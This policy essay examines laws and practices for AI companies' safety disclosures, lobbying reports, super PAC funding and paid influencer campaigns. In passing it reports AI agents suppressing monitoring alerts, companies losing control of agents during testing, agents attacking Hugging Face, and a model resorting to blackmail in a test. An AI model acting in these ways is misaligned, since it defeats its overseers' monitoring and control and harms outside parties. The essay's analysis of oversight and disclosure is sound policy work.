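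Companies that make safety promises together also risk antitrust lawsuits. AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Companies could face lawsuits for keeping a joint safety promise as well as for breaking one. Vague wording protects them against both, but it makes it harder to learn what they will actually do.

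### Whether liability makes companies say less

The main objection to all these rules is that a company can comply by saying nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, and that silence in interviews and posts is probably their safest course.

After the California ruling, Nike withheld its annual corporate responsibility report and told the Supreme Court that it had severely restricted what it said on social issues. But Nike was trying to persuade the Court that the ruling silenced companies, so it had a reason to make its silence conspicuous. In 2005, after the settlement but with California's ruling on commercial speech still in force, Nike published a new report that named more than 700 of its supplier factories, which few clothing companies had done. The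 ruling deprived the public of a few years of information, but it doesn't seem to have stopped Nike from speaking in the long run.

The evidence from OpenAI supports both sides. The company voluntarily disclosed many of the incidents that California now holds against it. The state's complaint uses its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, as well as research it published a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies might reasonably respond by publishing less. On the other hand, the state's investigation led OpenAI to tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. The state says, however, that OpenAI has otherwise given it little beyond public documents.

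The earlier example of a listener who hears "risk is low" shows when the objection holds. In 1,000 worlds, the self-interested company gave 180 false reassurances and 665 true ones, which lowered the listener's estimate of the chance of high risk from 30% to 21%. If liability halves the false reassurances and leaves the true ones alone, a reassurance should lower that estimate to 90 ÷ 755, or about 12%. But if cautious lawyers also halve the true reassurances, the estimate returns to 21%, and the listener hears a reassurance only half as often. Liability makes a company's reassurances more informative only if it deters a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones.

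The good-faith exception helps with this by giving a defence to companies that have evidence for their claims, but not to those that hid contrary evidence. General consumer law has no equivalent, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake. That is reasonable for a claim about a product's accuracy, which the company can test before advertising it, but harsher for a statement about a rare catastrophe, which it can't test in the same way.

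Lawmakers should worry most that these rules could silence admissions of danger, which tell the public more than reassurances do and which a company's lawyers would most like to prevent. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who accidentally break a safety rule can report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will then usually waive the penalty. Lawmakers could protect AI companies in a similar way, by barring the use of prompt, accurate incident reports as evidence that earlier safety claims were misleading. But a company could then use a report to avoid penalties for assurances it knew were false, so the protection shouldn't cover deliberate lies.

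The objection also depends on companies being free to say nothing. It is much weaker where the law requires a company to publish its risk assessments, as SB 53 does in part, because the ban on misleading statements then applies to a document the company must produce anyway.

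## Rules that make companies publish what they know about risk

A duty to publish gives people facts to check advertisements against, without restricting the advertisements. Suppose a trade association tells voters that AI companies reliably block requests for help with chemical weapons. A spending limit would reduce the number of voters who hear this, and the state bans on misleading safety claims wouldn't apply to the trade association. A duty to publish would let a reporter respond with the companies' own records.

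Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest of the document. Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Laws on risk disclosure matter most for facts that a company would rather keep to itself, so a lot depends on when it must publish and what it may leave out.

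### California and New York

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its publication duties apply to large developers. Each must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the danger that a model will evade oversight while the company uses it internally. If the developer changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

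When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

Companies don't have to publish such a report for a model they keep internal. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request.

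Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

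The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count under SB 53 only through the deception clause, and OpenAI could dispute that. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A report under SB 53 would have gone to the state but not to the public, which will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

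Companies may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A marked redaction is much better than a silent omission, because readers can infer bad news from a company's silence only if they know it had something to disclose.

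New York's RAISE Act will require nearly the same documents from January 2027 and allow similar redactions. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, giving large developers 72 hours to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell officials more than the American laws do, but to publish less. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But the Act itself requires them to publish only a summary of the training data.

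A code of practice gives more detailed rules, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a report that sets out the risk assessment and the case for release. They give the AI Office both documents in full unless national security law forbids it. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may cut anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

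| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework, and a report at each release | Nearly the same | Training data summary, and summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| For officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Incident reports | Full framework and model reports, incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
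| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Europe's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. An official with the full evidence can also catch a bad argument that a newspaper reader would have to accept. But voters can't use confidential evidence held in Brussels to answer an advertisement, and they have to trust the official to interpret it correctly. California's approach lets anyone look for errors, but much less of the evidence is available to them.

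### Proposals in Congress

On 24 September 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, announced the AI Systems Transparency Act, which the FTC would enforce (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill would make companies disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to stop models from operating dangerously or people from misusing them. It would cover both open and closed models and require companies to update their disclosures after a new release or a substantial change, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. The bill had not become law by early December.

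These duties would help someone choosing a chatbot for a child more than someone wondering whether the next model will be dangerous. A company can describe its safeguards without saying how often they fail.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill that the FTC would also enforce, would require companies to disclose more about how they build models, including details of training data and computing power. They would also have to describe a model's precautions on subjects such as biological weapons. Unlike the Senate bill, it exempts fully open-source models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. The proposal closest to frontier risk, a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according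 to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

A federal law's effect on state laws may matter as much as its own requirements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that AI companies want one federal transparency rule so that they don't have to follow several state ones. Their complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws altogether. By contrast, Trahan's new version would override only weaker ones. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a duty to describe safeguards in general terms, the public would learn less about frontier risk than it does now.

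### How informative the published reports have been

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, partly because it has let outsiders examine its reports. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought readers could learn little from it because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but that much of the evidence behind the argument was unpublished.

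The August report was better in one respect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

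METR could tell because it had spent 11 weeks inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that a technical report on one of Anthropic's released models had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

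Existing laws handle unreleased models worst. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR counted three such models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. SB 53 requires no public report on any of them before release.

METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI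 Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may well be right, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason.

Better access can make a review more reliable but harder for readers to check. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. The November team had seen training data and unpublished test scores, and lost most of its best evidence to redaction.

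Publication let an outsider test one of Anthropic's claims. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared the policy with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. On 10 November Anthropic said in its amended registration statement that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

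The test scores alone couldn't have settled the matter, because 1.9 is just under two and the confidence interval extends well to either side. Cotra's check worked because Anthropic had published a threshold specific enough for someone else to apply.

Comparisons across companies are cruder. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies in 2025 on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data to a model's effects after release. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed many of the indicators. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. IBM doesn't train the most capable models, so the public learns little about frontier risk from its score. The index also counts what a company has published without judging whether it is convincing, so a risk assessment with the weaknesses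 METR found in Anthropic's February report could still earn points.

### What the Constitution lets a state compel

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might owe court costs. A state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

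The Court read that permission narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that the law was probably unconstitutional because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. It added that it was not questioning long-permitted health and safety warnings.

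Most frontier developers are in California, so decisions of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit matter most to them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a political controversy, and it rejected the state's argument that the reports were facts about company policy. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting duty probably failed that test.

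*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided by the same court weeks earlier, is closer to AI safety. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content, and to hand the assessments to the state on request. The court held that the law probably compelled companies to give opinions, even though the assessments were not for publication. In 2023, it had also blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators disagreed that the chemical causes cancer.

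A law that makes companies publish the results of safety tests they have already run should be upheld under these decisions. The results are facts about the company's own product, and the state has a far stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in revealing how a website moderates posts. A requirement to publish a safety framework is also fairly secure if the company may write it in its own words.

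A duty to publish an estimate of catastrophic risk is much more vulnerable. Suppose a state required every frontier developer to report the yearly probability that its models would kill 50 people. The state could argue that "we put the risk at 1%" is a plain fact about what the company thinks, but *X Corp.* suggests that a state can't turn an opinion into a fact by asking for it in a report. Experts disagree enormously about the number, and politicians fight over it. The state's best answer is that these estimates, like safety warnings, concern what a product may do, not which speech is acceptable. A court might accept that for a model that attacks computer networks, but would be less likely to for one whose danger lies in the information it gives people.

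Lawmakers could instead require a company to publish any estimate it has already made. That is easier to defend in court, but it would reward companies that never make one. SB 53 takes a middle course by requiring a large developer to have a way of assessing catastrophic risk and to summarise the results, while letting it choose the method and not requiring a number. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also makes the reports harder to compare.

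AI companies have begun to use these arguments. At the end of 2025 xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. SB 53 should be less vulnerable to the trade secrets argument because it allows redactions. President Trump's order against state AI laws told the Commerce Department to look for any that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

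### Secrets, lawyers and unread reports

Publication can do harm. A full account of how a model helped testers make a pathogen would help someone who wanted to make one, and rivals may copy whatever made a model better. But a person familiar with past disputes told Reuters that the facts a company most wants to protect are often the ones an outsider needs to judge the danger. Reuters' October 2026 report, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

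Days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees would get roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic could not veto their findings. It could still require narrow redactions, which METR could question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

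The most useful part of this arrangement is the right to say whether a redaction affects the conclusions, and SB 53 gives that right to nobody outside the company. Lawmakers could add it cheaply by having a state official or an accredited evaluator read the full text and publish a short statement on whether the redacted parts would change a reasonable reader's mind.

Reports that lawyers have cleared tend to be long and vague, but it is harder to be vague about required figures. Anthropic has published some figures voluntarily, which Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes. In August 2026 its monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of the decisions that its research and engineering agents made. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the system blocked over 21,000 actions. Readers need both numbers to judge the scale for themselves,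 because the percentage alone sounds negligible. There is no agreed method for measuring this, so nobody can yet compare Anthropic's figure with one from OpenAI.

Some people worry that companies will disclose less if they are punished for candour. When Anthropic reported in May 2025 that a model had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, it received a good deal of abuse online, and Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* suggested that other companies might respond by revealing less. The article's examples of poor disclosure came before that incident, so they aren't evidence of such a response, but they do show that voluntary publication is unreliable. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late that March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without one, on the grounds that it wasn't a "frontier" model. SB 53 defines a frontier model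 by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't avoid the duty to publish by calling its model something else. Requiring every large developer to publish also means that the candid ones don't attract all the bad headlines.

Hardly any voters will read a safety report, but bloggers and journalists can read the documents and publish what they find. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and the security blogger who found the classifier gap in it posted his digest the next day. In May 2025 a journalist at the newsletter Obsolete compared versions of Anthropic's safety policy and found that the company had dropped a 2023 promise to define its next level of safeguards, including the warning signs for it, before training a model that needed the current level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* includes the company's reply that the old policy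 was outdated and that it had published a document marking the changes. Under SB 53, Anthropic would now also have to publish its reasons for a material change.

METR's November findings reached a wider audience. KSL in Utah and ETV Bharat in India ran the same news story, Infobae reported the findings in Spanish, and the careers advice group 80,000 Hours covered them in a podcast episode, which it also published as Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. KSL, Infobae and Rodriguez all mentioned the redactions. So specialists do read on the public's behalf, and journalists report what they find, including the caveats.

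But all of that coverage relied on one evaluator's judgment of evidence that none of the journalists could see. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. Anthropic has been scrutinised so closely mainly because it let outsiders in, so an audit requirement would also help with the companies that publish least.

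## Rules that reveal who is paying for a message

A duty to publish applies to what a company issues under its own name, but much of the paid speech about AI reaches the public under another name, such as Think Big, Build American AI or that of a lifestyle blogger with a million followers. Listeners who don't know that a company is behind a reassurance will trust it too much. In the earlier example, this mistake lowered their estimate of high risk from 21% to 4%. Requiring disclosure of who paid could prevent the mistake without stopping anyone from speaking.

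The United States has separate disclosure rules for contacting officials, advertising about candidates and selling products, but no general rule that speakers must say who paid them. A campaign that tells people AI needs no regulation, and names neither a candidate nor a product, can fall outside all three sets of rules.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company must register if it employs someone who makes more than one lobbying contact with federal officials and spends at least 20% of their time for the company on lobbying over any three months. Companies that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying are exempt. Registered companies report every quarter how much they spent, who lobbied for them, which chambers and agencies they approached and on what issues, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act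 Guidance* (2025).

Companies don't have to state in their lobbying reports what they asked for. The subjects OpenAI reported for the third quarter of 2026 included mechanisms for overseeing AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. A reader can't tell from that whether OpenAI wanted more oversight or less. This gap is serious because in 2022 the company pressed European officials for lighter rules than its public tone suggested.

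Even the spending figures are hard to use, because published totals differ. For July to September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Infobae puts the total at $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, puts it at $7.5 million.

Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' accounting. A company can count its spending either by the lobbying law's definitions (method A) or by the tax code's (method C), and must use the same method all year.

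| Spending on | Method A (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Method C (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with Congress | Counts | Counts |
| Contacts with the executive branch | Counts for a wide range of officials | Counts for far fewer officials |
| State and local legislation | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Advertising that urges the public to press officials | Doesn't count | Counts |

Nvidia's figure therefore can't be compared directly with the other two. It may be too high because it includes any state lobbying. It may also be too low because the tax method leaves out many contacts with executive officials, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010). The Commerce Department, an executive agency, writes the export rules that matter most to Nvidia. The tax method has counted local legislation only since 2018, according to *Do You Need to Include Local Lobbying*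 (2018), a note from the law firm Nossaman.

But accounting methods can't explain POGO's total, because the three published figures add up to $5.79 million whichever method each company used. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. That would count the fees twice, because under the House guidance companies are supposed to include them in their own totals. Infobae's other figures for Nvidia fit this explanation. It reports that Nvidia had spent $6.04 million by the end of September, and that its spending rose 53.5% between the second and third quarters. That leaves about $2.5 million for the first quarter, but UA.News reports that Nvidia's spending first passed $2 million in the third quarter.

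Other published totals also measure different things. Issue One, a political reform group, counted $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Comparing one company's reports over time is most reliable, provided the company keeps the same method. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

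The largest omission is grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press officials. The House guidance gives the example of a corporation that wants a new road around a city and hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements telling residents to contact their representatives. Under method A, the corporation must report the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees. Under method C, it must include the advertising, but only as part of a single total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the single total in *Federal Lobbying* (1999) because readers can't tell how much of it went on federal lobbying, state lobbying or appeals to the public.

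In 2007, a Senate ethics bill would have required firms to report paid grassroots campaigns. Senators removed that provision by 55 votes to 43, after religious and conservative groups objected that it would burden ordinary citizens who organise.

Build American AI has since said it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. It gathered most of them through Google and Meta ads that had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026, or a little over a dollar a name, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. One ad read "Congress must act now", but the letter the group drafted for supporters to send to legislators asked them to remove unnecessary regulations. Some people who signed up may have thought they were asking for stricter rules. Transformer also cites FEC data showing that Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. That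 is a tenth of the figure NOTUS reported, and it fits the super PAC's published accounts much better.

Lobbying law sometimes requires a group to name its backers. A registered group must list any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and actively takes part in planning or supervising that work. Donating or paying dues doesn't count as taking part. If Nathan Leamer was right that Build American AI's corporate funders "all have a say", and the group lobbies Congress through registered staff, its filings should name the companies that help to plan that lobbying. They don't have to name companies that pay only for its advertising.

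The European Union's lobbying register is broader than the American system because it covers campaigns aimed at the public as well as meetings with officials. Britain's register is narrower than the American one because it covers only consultants who lobby for clients, not companies' own lobbyists.

### Names on election advertisements

Federal law requires a super PAC to put its name on its advertisements and to say that no candidate authorised them, but the group can choose any name. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for Bellingcat, found that Think Big, an AI super PAC, told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another advertisement from an AI super PAC praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who sees the name "Think Big" has to search FEC filings to find out who funded it.

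A super PAC that forms shortly before a primary may be legally allowed to wait until after the vote to report its donors. Lead Left, a group with no known link to AI, spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries this way, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*.

Non-profits can more easily keep their donors secret. A non-profit that broadcasts an advertisement naming a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary must report the spending, even if the advertisement never mentions voting. But under a 2007 FEC rule, it only has to name donors who gave for that kind of advertising, and hardly any donors label their gifts that way. Since 2020, social welfare organisations haven't had to name their donors to the tax authorities in annual returns.

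In elections, the network that favours stricter AI rules has relied on this secrecy more than its rival has. By April 2026 Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The terms of Anthropic's gift mean it can't have been the source. Leading the Future's super PACs report their donors. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, although it lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue. One of its disclosed donors, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

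Cohen is right that donor secrecy is common, but that is a weak defence for a group that asks AI companies to be more open. Transformer notes that the two kinds of openness serve different purposes: risk disclosure helps people judge a technology, and donor disclosure helps prevent corruption. For information about frontier risk, though, Leading the Future's secrecy does at least as much harm, because it hides the donors behind Build American AI, whose advertisements are about AI itself. Public First Action also runs issue advertisements, but Anthropic's share of its money is public.

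The public can't always tell whether a non-profit has the money it says it will spend. In March 2026 a former White House official launched Innovation Council Action, a social welfare organisation that said it would spend $100 million promoting Donald Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending in federal and state election records or in the advertising archives of Google and Meta. The organisation said reports about its budget remained accurate, but the public can't check this until the organisation files its annual return.

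The Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint about the super PACs' Delaware companies on 5 May 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their addresses.

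The Campaign Legal Center argues that such new companies can't have supplied everything the super PACs listed, and must have passed the money to established firms. This is plausible but unproven. Federal law requires committees to name any such firms. The Center suggests that the firms may have wanted to avoid being seen working for an unpopular cause or for both parties at once. Voters would learn little about AI from the firms' names, but could learn whether a firm was also working for a candidate the super PAC supported, which would cast doubt on the super PAC's independence.

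Enforcement is slow and often fails. The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to agree before it can open an investigation, and it had too few members to vote in the second half of 2025.

### Paid influencers

A creator who takes money to praise a face cream has to say so, because the FTC treats an unlabelled paid endorsement as deceptive advertising. Political posts fall under the FEC, which has no equivalent rule (Tani, 2026, *Senate Democrat’s new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*). In 2022 the FEC extended its disclaimer rules to more internet advertising but left out payments to people who post on their own accounts. A campaign still has to report what it spends, but the post itself can look like a personal opinion.

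The FEC's authority is also limited, covering only elections. A post about beating China in AI doesn't sell a product or name a candidate, so neither agency's rules clearly apply to it.

Build American AI has paid for posts of this kind. WIRED reported in 2026 that the group had run a two-phase campaign, citing an employee of the marketing agency SM4 and creators who had received offers. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second, agencies offered about $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Suggested scripts had creators say that if China won, it could get their children's data and take American jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agencies encouraged creators to speak while cooking or looking after children,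 and that some creators refused because they disliked using such videos for political messages.

Some of the posts carried an advertising label but didn't say who had paid. One creator with 1.4 million Instagram followers posted such an advertisement on 1 April. Someone later added a line about being proud to work with Build American AI, according to *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, published by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. Most people who see a post see it in its first few days, so the correction probably came too late for nearly everyone. OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company, both denied funding the group, so even someone who read the added line would not have known whose money paid for the video.

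The Midas Project, a watchdog group that is critical of AI companies, found a larger set of campaigns by tracing links in influencers' posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by the group on 16 November 2026, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote AI-related articles for over a year. A typical link briefly sent the reader to an address at mycreator.studio, which contained codes for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators by the click, had used mycreator.studio in earlier campaigns, and many of the final links named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

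This method turned up more than 8,000 posts, most of them not about AI, and at least two dozen AI campaigns. The most common messages defended the Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Others attacked "AI doomers" or argued against regulation, and only three of the promoted articles were cautionary about AI. Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, although one carried an advertising label and named Build American AI.

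The articles may also have been advertisements. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in the campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Another site, Upward News, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours. A reader who clicked through from a post to check its claim would probably have reached another paid message.

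The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't identify its clients. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, reports that the investigation found no conclusive link to Nvidia, and that Urban Legend appeared to change how its links worked after the group contacted it, which will make the method harder to repeat. Urban Legend declined to comment. It takes clients with conflicting aims, so the three cautionary articles may mean that someone on the other side was also paying influencers. Some campaigns attacked OpenAI, so the 80 influencers can't all have been working for one OpenAI-friendly client.

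Six days earlier, the Midas Project had reported on more than 400 apparently fake accounts, many of them posing as ordinary Americans, including a nurse's aide and a data scientist. Since November 2025 the accounts had posted thousands of messages, mostly opposing limits on chip exports, but also dismissing concerns about AI and attacking Anthropic for its views on safety. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who ran them.

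A labelling law would do little about the fake accounts, because whoever runs them is already hiding their identity and may be outside the United States. It would work better on the influencers, who post under their own names and could lose their audience or income for breaking it.

### Whether naming the payer changes minds

In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance reform measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and published the results in 1994. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like voters who knew the details. The industry's position was a useful shortcut because voters understood what insurers wanted.

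That was a survey, so voters who knew the industry's position may also have differed in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed people an outside group's attack advertisement and told some of them about the group's donors. Those who were told were more supportive of the candidate under attack, though the effect depended on how the researchers presented the donor information. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that an attack from an unknown group was more effective than the same attack from a candidate, and that naming the group's donors removed the advantage.

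Dowling and Wichowsky's second paper (2015) suggests why groups with bland names are useful to candidates. In three experiments, participants saw identical attack ads attributed to different sponsors. They punished a candidate less for an attack when a party sponsored it, and less still when an outside group did. The most likely reason is that many participants didn't connect the group with the candidate.

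These effects may be smaller outside experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people and 49 real advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential race. The advertisements changed opinions only slightly, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group had sponsored them. Participants saw the sponsor's name but not its donors, so the study doesn't contradict Ridout, Franz and Fowler's result.

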